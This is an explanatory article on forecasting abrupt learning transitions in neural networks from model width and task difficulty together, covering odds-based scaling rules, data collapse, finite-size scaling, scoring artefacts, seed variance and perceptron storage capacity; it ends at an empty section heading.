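# Predicting sharp learning transitions from model size and task difficulty together

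## What a capacity-to-demand variable is

A capacity-to-demand variable is a single number that compares the size of a neural network with the difficulty of the task it has to learn. The simplest candidate is size divided by difficulty. If performance depends only on such a number, researchers can use experiments with small networks on easy versions of a task to predict when larger networks will start to succeed on harder versions, even when the change from failure to success is abrupt.

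Such a number is wanted because some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and held that nobody could predict the jump by extrapolating from the smaller models. That extrapolation considered only changes in model scale. Varying task difficulty as well could help, because a jump that no tested model has shown on the hard version of a task may already have happened at a smaller size on the easy version.

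### Width, parameters and training runs

A neural network is a stack of layers, each a row of simple numerical units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, transforms it and passes the result on. The weights are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The width, w, is the number of units in a layer, and the depth is the number of layers. Two neighbouring layers of width w have w × w weights between them, so doubling the width at fixed depth roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

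*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts the parameter count of a transformer, the design behind current language models, at 12 × layers × width². A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.47 billion parameters by this formula. The formula leaves out the embedding table, which turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers and grows only in proportion to the width. This omission hardly matters in a large network but matters a lot in a small one. With 2 layers of width 128, the formula gives about 0.4 million parameters, but an embedding table for the study's 50,257 word fragments adds 6.4 million, so doubling the width multiplies the total by 2.1 instead of 4. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), a study of language models whose units communicate in discrete pulses, the vocabulary tables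 make up 15 to 67% of all parameters. The count therefore grows as the square of the width only for parameters inside the layers and at fixed depth. If depth grows in proportion to width, the count grows as the cube.

A training run starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. Both are fixed by a number called the seed, and two runs that differ only in the seed can end very differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. As the networks got wider at fixed depth, the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. For a task like this, "success"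 is best read as the chance that a run succeeds. In other experiments, it means the accuracy of a single trained network over many questions. The same formula can describe either quantity, but each needs its own curve.

Difficulty, q, is a number that ranks versions of the same task by how hard they are. It can be, for example, the number of facts the network has to store, the number of digits in the sums, or the number of steps in a chain of reasoning.

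*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example of a sharp transition in very small transformers, with widths from 8 to 362, trained on nested arithmetic such as the maximum of 3 and the sum of 4 and 5. Accuracy on a given operation stays low over a range of small networks, then climbs to nearly 100%, and networks larger than that succeed reliably. The size at which accuracy climbs depends on the operation. Picking the largest or smallest number takes the smallest networks, finding the median takes somewhat larger ones, and modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where the count starts again after a fixed number) takes roughly ten times the parameters of the easiest operations. These results rank the operations by difficulty, but a rule that combines width and difficulty needs a numerical measure of difficulty.

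### The joint rule

The rule is easiest to write with odds. If a run succeeds with probability p, the odds of success are p / (1 − p): 1 at a success rate of 50%, 9 at 90%, and 1/9 at 10%. The simplest rule makes the odds proportional to a power of width and inversely proportional to a power of difficulty:

p / (1 − p) = C · w^a / q^b

Here a is the width exponent, b is the difficulty exponent, and C is a constant for the task and the way of training. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a straight-line formula:

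ln[p / (1 − p)] = a · ln w − b · ln q + ln C

School test designers use the same form in their simplest model, where the log-odds of a right answer equal the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. Here, a · ln w corresponds to ability and b · ln q to difficulty.

The threshold width W is the width at which half the runs succeed. There the odds are 1, so W^a = q^b / C, and

W = C^(−1/a) · q^(b/a)

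The threshold width W therefore grows as q^γ, where γ = b/a is the exponent ratio. Substituting W into the rule gives odds of (w/W)^a. Since W is proportional to q^γ, the success rate depends on width and difficulty only through the ratio w/q^γ, which is the capacity-to-demand variable.

The exponents a and b also determine how sharp the transition is. Between a 10% and a 90% success rate, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The odds are proportional to w^a, so the width has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/a). The same change takes a factor of 81^(1/b) in difficulty. Biochemists have long used the same curve, which they call the Hill function, first for the binding of oxygen to haemoglobin. *Ultrasensitive response motifs*, a paper on signalling inside cells, gives the same factor of 81 for an exponent of 1. *Effect of magnitude and variability of energy of activation* inverts the formula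 to compute the exponent as ln 81 divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 90% dose to the 10% dose. By the same formula, if a network's success rate rises from 10% to 90% over one doubling of width, a ≈ 6.3.

Suppose a = 4 and b = 8, so that γ = 2, and suppose half the runs succeed at width 100 when the difficulty is 10. (The figures are made up for illustration.)

| Difficulty q | Width for 10% success | Threshold width (50%) | Width for 90% success | Parameters at threshold, relative to the first row |
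|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 100 | 173 | 1 |
| 20 | 231 | 400 | 693 | 16 |
| 40 | 924 | 1,600 | 2,771 | 256 |

Each doubling of difficulty requires 4 times the width, or about 16 times the parameters at fixed depth. In every row, the success rate rises from 10% to 90% when width grows by a factor of 3, or parameters by a factor of about 9. It falls from 90% to 10% when difficulty grows by a factor of only 81^(1/8), or about 1.7. For example, a network of width 100 succeeds in 99.6% of runs at difficulty 5, 50% at difficulty 10 and 0.4% at difficulty 20. The transition therefore looks sharper to an experimenter who varies difficulty than to one who varies width, even though the same rule governs both.

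Real networks can depart from the formula in several ways. The formula doesn't account for correct guesses, so accuracy on a multiple-choice test has to be rescaled between chance and the best attainable score before the formula applies. It also gives every network some chance of success, however small. Zhao and colleagues found no successful runs at their smallest width, then a distinct group of successes as soon as the width reached 128 units. Finding 0 successes in 200 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so this result alone does not rule out the formula. Their one-layer networks are a clearer problem because they failed to generalise at every width tried. For these networks C is in effect zero, and no amount of width makes up for the missing depth. In a separate counting task, wider networks did worse on average within a certain range, which no positive width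 exponent can reproduce.

### Three rival claims

Plotting success against width at several difficulties might give several S-shaped curves, each further to the right than the last. If success depends only on w/q^γ, replotting all the points against that ratio puts them on a single curve, which physicists call a data collapse. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports one from 350 training runs of 500-neuron networks on modular tasks with different moduli (the modulus is the number at which the count starts again). The accuracy curves fall together when training time is multiplied by a power of the modulus. But the horizontal axis there is time, at one fixed width, and time is measured from the average transition at each modulus. This aligns the transitions before any rescaling, so the result is evidence that the curves share a shape but little evidence about where the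 transitions fall, which a capacity-to-demand variable must also predict.

Three claims about such data compete:

- The plain ratio w/q is enough. The threshold width then doubles whenever the difficulty doubles, and within the joint rule a = b. A threshold that grows clearly faster or slower than in proportion to difficulty refutes this.
- One variable is enough, but with unequal exponents: w/q^γ with γ different from 1. Curves that change shape refute it, for instance if the climb from 10% to 90% spans a factor of 3 in width at one difficulty and a factor of 10 at another. So do two networks with the same w/q^γ and plainly different success rates.
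- No single variable is enough. What would refute this, for a given task and way of training, is a collapse that also holds for widths and difficulties left out of the fit of γ. It can never fall for all tasks at once, because there is always some further quantity to vary.

Unequal exponents also appear in a related problem. Kaplan and colleagues found that how much a language model's performance suffers from having too little training text depends on N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text. A model with eight times the parameters needs only about five times the text to keep that effect the same. This ratio compares model size with data rather than with task difficulty, but it also combines two quantities into one variable.

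In a more recent case, the location of a transition follows a simple law but its shape does not. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave language models a list of K name-and-value pairs and asked for one of the values. Across 11 models of up to 3 billion parameters, the K at which recall falls halfway to chance grows as N^0.82, where N is the number of parameters, so twice as many pairs need about 2.3 times the parameters. The confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so the results are also consistent with a plain ratio of parameters to pairs. The steepness of the curves ranges from 0.5 to 1.8 across the models, which is too wide for them to collapse onto one curve. By the 81 formula, the fall from 90% to 10% of retained recall would take a factor of about 11 in K for the steepest curve and about 6,700 for the flattest,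 far outside anything measured. Ravulapalli and Chadha also show that the exponent of 0.82 holds only for the halfway point because the steepness varies, whereas with a common steepness the exponent would be the same at any required level of recall. The 11 models come from four families with different training, however, so the differences in steepness may reflect how developers trained the models more than how large they are.

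The case against a single variable comes mostly from networks that learn several tasks at once. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), a simple linear network learns 32 tasks that are equally hard and differ only in how often they appear in training. Each task's threshold width almost exactly equals its frequency rank, so the rarest task needs a network about 32 times as wide as the most common one. A variable built from width and the task's own difficulty doesn't capture this difference. In modular addition, Both and colleagues found that mixing in multiplication problems cut the network size needed for addition by a factor of about 3.6 on average, as long as the modulus was not prime. Whether such results refute a single variable depends on what counts as demand. If frequency rank is the measure of demand, the 32 tasks closely follow the simple capacity-to-demand ratio, but that rank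 can't be determined from the task alone.

### Why an exponent needs a stated measure of difficulty

The same freedom affects every statement about unequal exponents. In the worked case, the odds are proportional to w^4/q^8. If we measure difficulty by Q = q² instead, the odds are proportional to w^4/Q^4. The difficulty exponent drops from 8 to 4, γ drops from 2 to 1, and the plain ratio w/Q is enough, even though the networks are the same. If q is the number of items in a list, Q is roughly twice the number of pairs among them, and neither is obviously the true difficulty. So "the exponents are unequal" or "difficulty matters more than width" means little without a stated measure of difficulty.

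*Boule or Baguette?* (2026) studies transitive inference, which means working out that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C. It measures the task's difficulty by depth and breadth, and examines how each relates to the width a network needs to master its training examples. The exponent for depth may differ from the exponent for breadth, so a γ reported for transitive inference needs to specify which of the two it refers to.

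Under some changes of unit, the threshold no longer follows a power law. The difficulty of an addition problem can be measured by the number of digits or by the size of the numbers, which grows tenfold with each extra digit. If the threshold grows as a power of the number of digits, it grows only as a power of the logarithm of the numbers' size, so no fixed γ fits when difficulty is measured by size.

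The definition must also state how size is measured. If size is measured in parameters instead of width, at fixed depth, the width exponent of 4 in the worked case becomes 2 and γ doubles to 4. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the exponents fitted to two-layer language models depend on whether the parameter count includes the embedding table. It agrees with earlier work that attributed a major part of the disagreement between two well-known scaling laws to this choice. The scoring rule matters too, and there is a long dispute over how far it creates the jumps. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhilin Zhao (2026) includes the series of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule in the definition of an ability, and the definition of an exponent should include them too.

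Whether the curves collapse does not depend on the unit used to measure difficulty. On a logarithmic width axis, a collapse means that the curves for different difficulties have the same shape and differ only by a horizontal shift, and relabelling the difficulties does not move the curves. Defining a task's difficulty as its threshold width makes γ equal 1 by construction, but the variable then no longer predicts where any threshold lies, so only the shared shape can be tested. The exponent is informative when difficulty comes from the task itself, as a count of facts, digits or steps that the experimenter fixes before training any networks.

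## How the exponents are estimated and checked

To estimate the width exponent a and the difficulty exponent b, researchers need a grid of training runs that covers several widths and difficulties, with several seeds in each cell. Depth, training length and the scoring rule stay the same across all runs, because changing any of them can move the threshold.

### From a grid of runs to an exponent

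Suppose a team trains networks of eight widths, doubling from 8 to 1,024, on tasks of difficulty 10, 20, 40 and 80, with 50 seeds for each of the 32 combinations of width and difficulty. Before the first run, the team defines success, say as 90% accuracy on unseen examples. For each combination, it then records the share of the 50 runs that succeed. Near the threshold, this share has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The error would be about 16 points with 10 seeds and 29 points with 3.

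For each difficulty, the team then finds the two neighbouring widths with success rates on either side of 50% and interpolates between them on a logarithmic scale. This gives the threshold widths:

| Difficulty | Threshold width | Increase over previous row | Slope between rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | | |
| 20 | 66 | 2.06 | 1.04 |
| 40 | 125 | 1.89 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 260 | 2.08 | 1.06 |

Since the threshold W grows as q^γ, plotting ln W against ln q gives a straight line with slope γ. The best-fit slope is 1.00, so the plain ratio w/q fits these thresholds. The points lie very close to the line, but scatter is hard to estimate from only four points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.92 to 1.08. As a check, a fit that leaves out the hardest task predicts a threshold width of 251 at difficulty 80, and the observed value is 260.

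The fit uses logarithms, and this choice can change the estimated exponent. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) applies a similar procedure to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At four values of a difficulty number K, from 5 to 36, it finds the highest learning rate at which all three seeds succeed and the lowest at which any seed fails, and places the boundary at their geometric mean. The published boundary is proportional to K^−0.83, with an uncertainty of 0.16 in the exponent. A least-squares fit to the learning rates reproduces this exponent, but a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the same four boundaries has a slope of about −1.09. The large learning rates dominate the fit in ordinary units, which leaves the published curve about 70% too high at K = 36. The amount of training data also grew in proportion to K, so the exponent might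 reflect the data instead, as the paper acknowledges.

The threshold set by the "all three seeds" criterion also depends on the number of seeds. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, all three succeed with probability p³, which reaches one half at p = 0.79. With ten seeds, the same criterion would put the threshold at a success rate of 93%. A threshold defined as a 50% success rate would not change with the number of seeds.

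The straight line gives only the ratio γ = b/a. To get a and b separately, the team fits the logarithmic form of the joint rule to all 1,600 runs at once, recording each run as a success or a failure, and chooses the a, b and C that make the observed outcomes most probable. For example, if the success rate at difficulty 10 rises from 20% at width 16 to 80% at width 64, the odds rise from 1/4 to 4. The odds grow by a factor of 16 while the width grows by a factor of 4. Since 4² = 16, a = 2, and with γ = 1, b = 2 as well.

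This logistic fit fails when the transition is narrower than the spacing of the widths. Every cell then shows either no successes or only successes, and the fitted a and b grow without limit. The team then knows only that each threshold lies between two neighbouring widths. If each width is double the last, using the geometric mean of the two as the estimate can miss the true threshold by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction. Over the four difficulties in the example, such errors can shift γ by as much as 0.4. The team could reduce these errors by adding widths near the threshold, but not by adding seeds.

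### Testing for a collapse

A straight line through the 50% thresholds shows where the transitions lie, but a data collapse also requires the curves to have the same shape. The simplest test is to repeat the line fit at other success rates. Under the joint rule, the widths that give 20%, 50% and 80% success differ by constant factors, so all three lines have the same slope. The next table extends the example in two ways that share the same 50% thresholds.

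| Difficulty | 50% width | 20% and 80% widths, same shape | 20% and 80% widths, changing shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 16 and 64 | 16 and 64 |
| 20 | 66 | 33 and 132 | 28 and 147 |
| 40 | 125 | 63 and 250 | 49 and 338 |
| 80 | 260 | 130 and 520 | 84 and 776 |

When the curves keep the same shape, every line has a slope of about 1.0. When their shape changes, the slopes are 0.8 at 20% success, 1.0 at 50% and 1.2 at 80%. In that case, a network at twice its threshold width succeeds in 80% of runs at difficulty 10 but only about 70% at difficulty 80, although w/q is nearly the same (6.4 and 6.5). Changing γ cannot fix this, because γ only shifts the curves sideways. The error grows with extrapolation. At difficulty 640, a slope of 1.0 gives a width of about 4,100 for 80% success, while a slope of 1.2 gives about 9,400.

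Ravulapalli and Chadha worked out the size of this effect for their recall curves, in which the number of pairs a model can handle grows as a power of its parameter count N. If β is the steepness of a model's curve, the exponent at a required recall level r is

α_r = α_50 + ln[(1 − r) / r] · Cov(ln N, 1/β) / Var(ln N)

The last factor is the slope of a straight-line fit of 1/β against ln N, which is positive if larger models have flatter curves. In that case, the exponent is lower at 90% recall, where the logarithm is −2.2, than at 50%, and size helps less with reliable recall than the headline exponent suggests. One model can also be ahead of another at 50% recall but behind it at 90%. Ravulapalli and Chadha derived these results from the fitted curves and did not observe such a reversal.

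To judge a collapse by more than eye, physicists compute a cost. *On the criticality of the configuration-space statistical geometry* (2025) sorts the points from all system sizes by their rescaled horizontal position and computes

cost = Σ |Y(j+1) − Y(j)| / (max Y − min Y) − 1

where Y(j) is the height of the j-th point. If all the points lie on one rising curve, the steps add up to exactly the distance from bottom to top, and the cost is 0. If the points from different sizes lie on different curves, the path from point to point zigzags and the cost rises. For the changing-shape example, with γ = 1 and five widths from a quarter of the threshold to four times the threshold at difficulties 10 and 80, the cost is about 0.32. *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling* proposed another measure that is zero for a perfect collapse, and minimising it recovered the known exponents of a standard phase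 transition.

Noise between seeds increases the mismatch between the rescaled curves even if the rule is right, so judging a collapse requires a standard for how much mismatch to accept. *Nonequilibrium Critical Scaling of a Squeezing Phase Transition* (2025) uses a mismatch score that accounts for measurement errors, and counts a minimum of 2 or less as a good collapse. It takes the exponent's uncertainty to be the range over which the score stays within 1 of its minimum. *Percolation and Criticality in Hyperuniform Networks* (2026) minimises the variance between the rescaled curves and estimates the uncertainty by bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the simulated systems with replacement and refitting each time.

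For neural networks, the bootstrap resamples seeds. In the example, the team would draw 50 runs with replacement from each cell, recompute the thresholds and γ, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recomputed γ values is the interval for γ. If one seed supplies runs at several difficulties, the team has to draw all its runs together, because they may succeed or fail together. If a cell has no successes, every redraw of it also has none, so the bootstrap treats a small success rate there as exactly zero.

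Even a good collapse may not identify the underlying scaling law. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) fits two different scaling laws to the losses of pruned networks, and both collapse the data about equally well. Under the ordinary power law, the fitted exponent ν is at least about 8, so the horizontal axis stretches by N^(1/8) or less, a factor of at most about 1.33 for a tenfold larger network. Over a modest range of sizes, such a weak power is hard to distinguish from a logarithm. The best exponent can also depend on the quantity measured. In tests on modular arithmetic, *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* found a best-fitting ν of 1.50 for accuracy curves and 1.39 for transition times.

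### Finite-size scaling

Physicists can simulate only finite systems, in which a transition looks blurred even if it would be perfectly sharp in an infinite one. Finite-size scaling infers the sharp transition from the way the blurred curves change with size. Zhilin Zhao gives the formula for a model's ability as

A = F((λ − λc) · s^(1/ν)) + s^(−ω) · G((λ − λc) · s^(1/ν))

- A is the measured ability, such as accuracy or the share of successful runs.
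- λ is the quantity the experimenter varies, for example the number of facts to store per unit of width.
- λc is the critical value of λ, where the transition lies in the limit of very large systems.
- s is the size of the system, for example the width.
- ν sets how fast the transition narrows. The range of λ over which A climbs shrinks as s^(−1/ν), so with ν = 2 a system 100 times as large makes the climb over a tenth of the range.
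- F is the common curve onto which the data fall in a collapse.
- G is the shape of the leading correction for small systems, and ω sets how quickly this correction fades. With ω = 0.5, its weight is 0.32 at s = 10, 0.10 at s = 100 and 0.03 at s = 1,000.

Without the correction, the formula is A = F((λ − λc) · s^(1/ν)). At λ = λc the argument of F is zero for every size s, so all the curves cross at A = F(0). Researchers can look for this crossing without knowing ν.

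Under the joint rule, going from 10% to 90% success requires multiplying the width by the same factor at every difficulty, whereas under the finite-size scaling formula, the transition sharpens as the system grows. Two networks with the same λ but different sizes then have different success rates, except at λc, so the ratio of capacity to demand is not enough to predict success. The data still collapse onto one curve if size enters a second time, through s^(1/ν). If the measured curves get steeper with width, this formula is therefore worth trying before concluding that no single variable works.

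Fitting the correction requires a wide range of sizes. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 50 seeds per condition on modular addition but varied the modulus only from 53 to 397, a factor of 7.5. They judged that, over this range, collapse gave unreliable estimates of the exponents and the data could not pin down fits with a correction term, so they relied on curve crossings and the growth of fluctuations instead. They also object to using width as s, because they think widening a network changes the kind of system under study, whereas increasing the modulus enlarges one family of tasks and leaves the network the same. Forecasting what larger networks will do still requires varying the network, but the objection is a reason not to assume that an exponent measured on one architecture applies to another.

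### Scoring rules that create jumps

In 2022 and 2023, researchers disputed whether the sudden abilities of large language models were real or a product of the scoring. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that they were a product of the scoring. On many tests, an answer earns credit only if every token (a word, word fragment or digit) is right. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it produces a perfect ten-token answer 0.1% of the time. At 0.8 per token the rate is 11%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Steady improvement on single tokens can therefore appear as a long run of near-zero scores followed by a sudden rise.

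Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a count of the edits needed to correct each answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on all-or-nothing accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, at most 5 of 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the reported cases were probably artefacts, but they did not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

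The same arithmetic produces a joint law for size and difficulty. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) counts a success when the correct token is among the model's top k candidates at each of L consecutive positions. If the error per token shrinks as a power of model size S, the success probability is

p = exp(−c · L / S^α)

and depends only on S^α/L, which is a capacity-to-demand variable with answer length as the difficulty. The size needed for 50% success grows as L^(1/α). Going from 10% to 90% takes a factor of about 22^(1/α) in size, however long the answer is. Longer answers thus move the curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper. The jump looks sudden because success stays near zero for more of the tested models. For this reason a clean collapse is weak evidence of a change inside the networks: an all-or-nothing score applied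 to smoothly improving models is enough to produce one.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities*, replied that a smoother score doesn't measure what users care about, such as whether a program runs. They kept the all-or-nothing score and measured it more finely, by sampling up to 100,000 answers per question until one passed. A model with 410 million parameters solved none of 41 film-title puzzles with one sample each, but it solved 31 of them within 10,000 samples. They used smaller models to predict the code-writing score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model to within 0.05%. Their standard curve is p = exp(−c/N^α), which becomes a straight line when ln(−ln p) is plotted against ln N. On some tasks performance improved too fast to fit any such line, and they proposed reserving the word "emergence" for these cases.

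The method needs care at low success rates. The estimate is unbiased only if researchers average the number of attempts over many repetitions. If they instead stop at the first success and divide one by the number of attempts, their estimate of a true rate of 0.1% will be nearly seven times too high on average. This makes the smallest models look better than they are and flattens the curve.

Later experiments showed that changing the score does not remove every jump. When Zhao and colleagues rescored their addition networks by the largest loss on any single digit, a continuous measure, the runs still split into two groups. A team estimating exponents can avoid much of the dispute by recording both a continuous score and the success rate for every run. If the continuous score improves steadily across the supposed transition, the fitted exponents mostly reflect the scoring rule.

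### Runs stopped too early

A run that fails within its training budget may lack the capacity for the task, or it may need more time. *Marginals Before Conditionals* counts a learning rate of 0.002 as failing at K = 36 under a limit of 50,000 steps, but it also reports a transition time of 68,350 steps for the same setting. A longer limit would probably have moved the boundary between success and failure and lowered the exponent.

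The distortion is worse when harder tasks take longer to learn. Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained small transformers from scratch on their recall task, and the median time to success grew as the number of pairs to the power of 2.58 in one implementation and 2.12 in another, so doubling the number of pairs takes 4 to 6 times as many steps. Under a fixed step limit, runs on the hardest tasks are the first to end before they succeed. If wider networks also learn faster, they can learn hard tasks within the limit when narrower networks can't. Hard tasks then appear to need more width than they do, and the estimate of γ is too large.

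Leaving out the unfinished runs can bias the exponent. If 60% of runs succeed in time, the median among them is the 30th percentile of all runs, and this shift changes with difficulty because the share of finished runs does. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that the bias can go in either direction. Their own exponents describe only the runs that succeeded, and removing one cell with just two runs lowers the exponent of 2.12 to 1.7.

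A direct way to separate capacity from training time is to help the network find the solution. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour according to a rule about their neighbours. With 512 cells per row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention patterns (the weights that determine which earlier cells the model uses) towards the correct neighbours, the same architecture learned the task almost immediately. It therefore had enough capacity, and a width threshold estimated from the unaided runs would have measured how hard the solution is to find.

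### Chance between seeds

Baherwani and colleagues also measured how much luck matters in ordinary language models. They used Pythia, a public series of models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Each model had to continue a text correctly, for example by repeating a sequence that had appeared earlier. The researchers counted the ability as present once the right token was the model's most likely next token, and searched the 154 saved copies for the first one where this happened.

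On the repetition task, some seeds at the smaller sizes never succeeded, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, but when they succeeded varied widely between seeds of the same size. The probability of the right token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. When the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 attention heads (the parts of the model that select which earlier tokens to use) from the copy just after the jump and put them into the copy just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. This ties the jump to a specific change inside the network, which a scoring artefact would not explain. However, the tasks were simple, and most of the analysis used a single example per task.

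Ten seeds also leave the success rates uncertain. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%, so the results at 160 million and 410 million parameters don't show that success is certain there. With three seeds and a true rate of 50%, all three runs agree a quarter of the time, and the cell then looks like a clear success or a clear failure. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports results for three seeds at each of four widths. One run failed completely at width 192 and another at width 256, and width 128 had the best average. A researcher with only one seed per width could have concluded that wider networks do worse.

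Zhao and colleagues found the same split in larger models. They took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and retrained each model 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the 0.5-billion-parameter model failed to answer in the required format in some runs and reached at least the 25% expected from guessing in the rest. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level consistently.

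Runs with the same seed may not be independent. In the recall networks that Ravulapalli and Chadha trained from scratch, the variance in success rate across 24 seeds was about nine times what independent runs would produce. The true standard error is then about three times the one calculated by assuming independence, so an interval for γ based on that assumption will be much too narrow.

### A published exponent checked against its data

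Mehta and Gupta (2025), in *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning*, report how the model size needed for in-context learning grows with the depth of a task. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The depth h is 0 for fitting a straight-line relationship and 2, 3 or 4 for decision trees, which reach an answer through h yes-or-no questions. Each prompt contains k = 10 examples. According to the paper, the critical size grows as h^3.8, with an uncertainty of 0.3, in line with a theoretical formula proportional to (k · h)^(2(h+1)). The full set of critical sizes supports neither:

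| Depth h | Critical size | Increase over previous tree | Slope in h | Increase under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | | | |
| 2 | 300,000 | | | |
| 3 | 2,000,000 | 6.7 | 4.7 | about 10,000 |
| 4 | 15,000,000 | 7.5 | 7.0 | about 16,000 |

The slopes between neighbouring trees are 4.7 and then 7.0, and the best straight line through all three trees has a slope of 5.6. The row for h = 0 can't be used to support the figure, because zero has no logarithm. Counting depth from 1 instead of 0 makes all four rows usable but gives a slope of 2.8. The theoretical formula is even further off, since it implies increases of more than ten thousandfold per level, while the listed sizes grow about sevenfold.

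The slopes rise because the critical size grows by a nearly constant factor per level, which is exponential growth in h. If we measure difficulty by the number of final answers in a full tree, 2^h, the slopes are 2.7 and 2.9, and a power law with an exponent of about 2.8 fits well. Three points can't establish this alternative, but it raises the predicted critical size for a tree of depth 5 from about 35 million, using the published exponent, to about 106 million.

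Other details make the thresholds hard to trust. Mehta and Gupta define size as depth times width. They describe experiments on networks of up to 32 layers and widths of up to 1,024, so the largest has a size of 32,768, which is below all four critical sizes. Their comparisons of deep and wide networks use sizes up to 10 million, still below the 15 million given for h = 4. They set the critical size where the error first falls significantly below that of random guessing, so a larger test set moves the threshold to smaller networks. They also report that theory and experiment agree within 5% on how fast errors fall with size, but the theoretical values they list for h from 1 to 4 (0.33, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20) do not match the paper's own formula, which gives 0.25, 0.17, 0.13 and 0.10. The exponent of 3.8 is therefore not a usable estimate of how size requirements grow with difficulty.

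### Joint estimates so far

Few studies directly estimate a and b from one grid of widths and difficulties. The closest is the recall study by Ravulapalli and Chadha, which tested 12 models at loads of up to 64 pairs with six seeds per cell. The models were already trained, so the seeds could vary only the test material. The steepness of each model's curve serves as b, and multiplying it by 0.82 gives the exponent for parameters, which ranges from about 0.4 to 1.5 across the models.

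The link between size and recall is fairly robust within that set. It persists when the researchers replace the halfway point with the area under the recall curve, which also lets them include the one model whose halfway point lay beyond the largest load. But the fit only covers models up to 3 billion parameters, and a coarser measurement on a wider range of models gives weaker support for the link. In the Pythia series, recall fell halfway to chance at 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 pairs as the models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

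Other studies cover parts of the problem. *Boule or Baguette?* relates the width needed for transitive inference to the depth and breadth of the task, using a theory that assumes far more units than symbols. Baherwani and colleagues varied width and difficulty in separate sweeps, each with the other held fixed, so their results can't show whether the curves for different difficulties share a shape. The number of runs is hardly an obstacle for small networks. Bi and colleagues trained 6,500 networks for their main sweep of modular addition alone, about four times as many as the hypothetical grid of eight widths and four difficulties would need.

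## Storing facts in a weight matrix

Storage tasks are the easiest place to look for an exact exponent. Their difficulty is measured by the number of items to store, and random items contain no pattern for a network to exploit. Mathematicians can therefore calculate, without training any networks, the model size below which storage is impossible.

### The perceptron's critical load

The perceptron has the oldest threshold of this kind. It is a single unit that multiplies N inputs by N weights, adds up the products and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Suppose it has to learn P random input patterns, each with a label chosen by coin toss. Thomas Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, counted the labellings that such a unit can produce. The chance that a random labelling is one of them equals the chance of at most N − 1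 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which is one half when P = 2N. For large N, suitable weights almost certainly exist if there are fewer than two patterns per weight, and almost certainly don't if there are more. Physicists call P/N the load, and they call its value at the transition, here 2, the critical load or storage capacity.

Elizabeth Gardner reached the same value in 1988 by calculating the volume of all weight settings that fit the patterns and finding the load at which it shrinks to nothing. Her method also covers a safety margin κ, which requires every sum to clear zero by at least κ on the correct side. Her formula, which Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks*, give as an integral, works out to

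critical load = 1 / [(1 + κ²) · Φ(κ) + κ · φ(κ)]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The formula assumes random ±1 inputs and labels, weights of fixed total length and a very large N. The critical load is 2 with no margin and falls to 0.52 at κ = 1.

If the number of inputs counts as the width, the threshold width is P/2 and γ = 1. But the ratio of width to threshold width does not determine the success rate by itself. By Cover's formula, the chance that a solution exists falls from 90% to 10% as the load rises from 1.83 to 2.19 with 100 weights, but from 1.98 to 2.02 with 10,000. Fitting the joint rule would give a difficulty exponent b of about 24 with 100 weights and about 240 with 10,000. The perceptron instead follows the finite-size scaling formula with ν = 2.

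### From labels to facts

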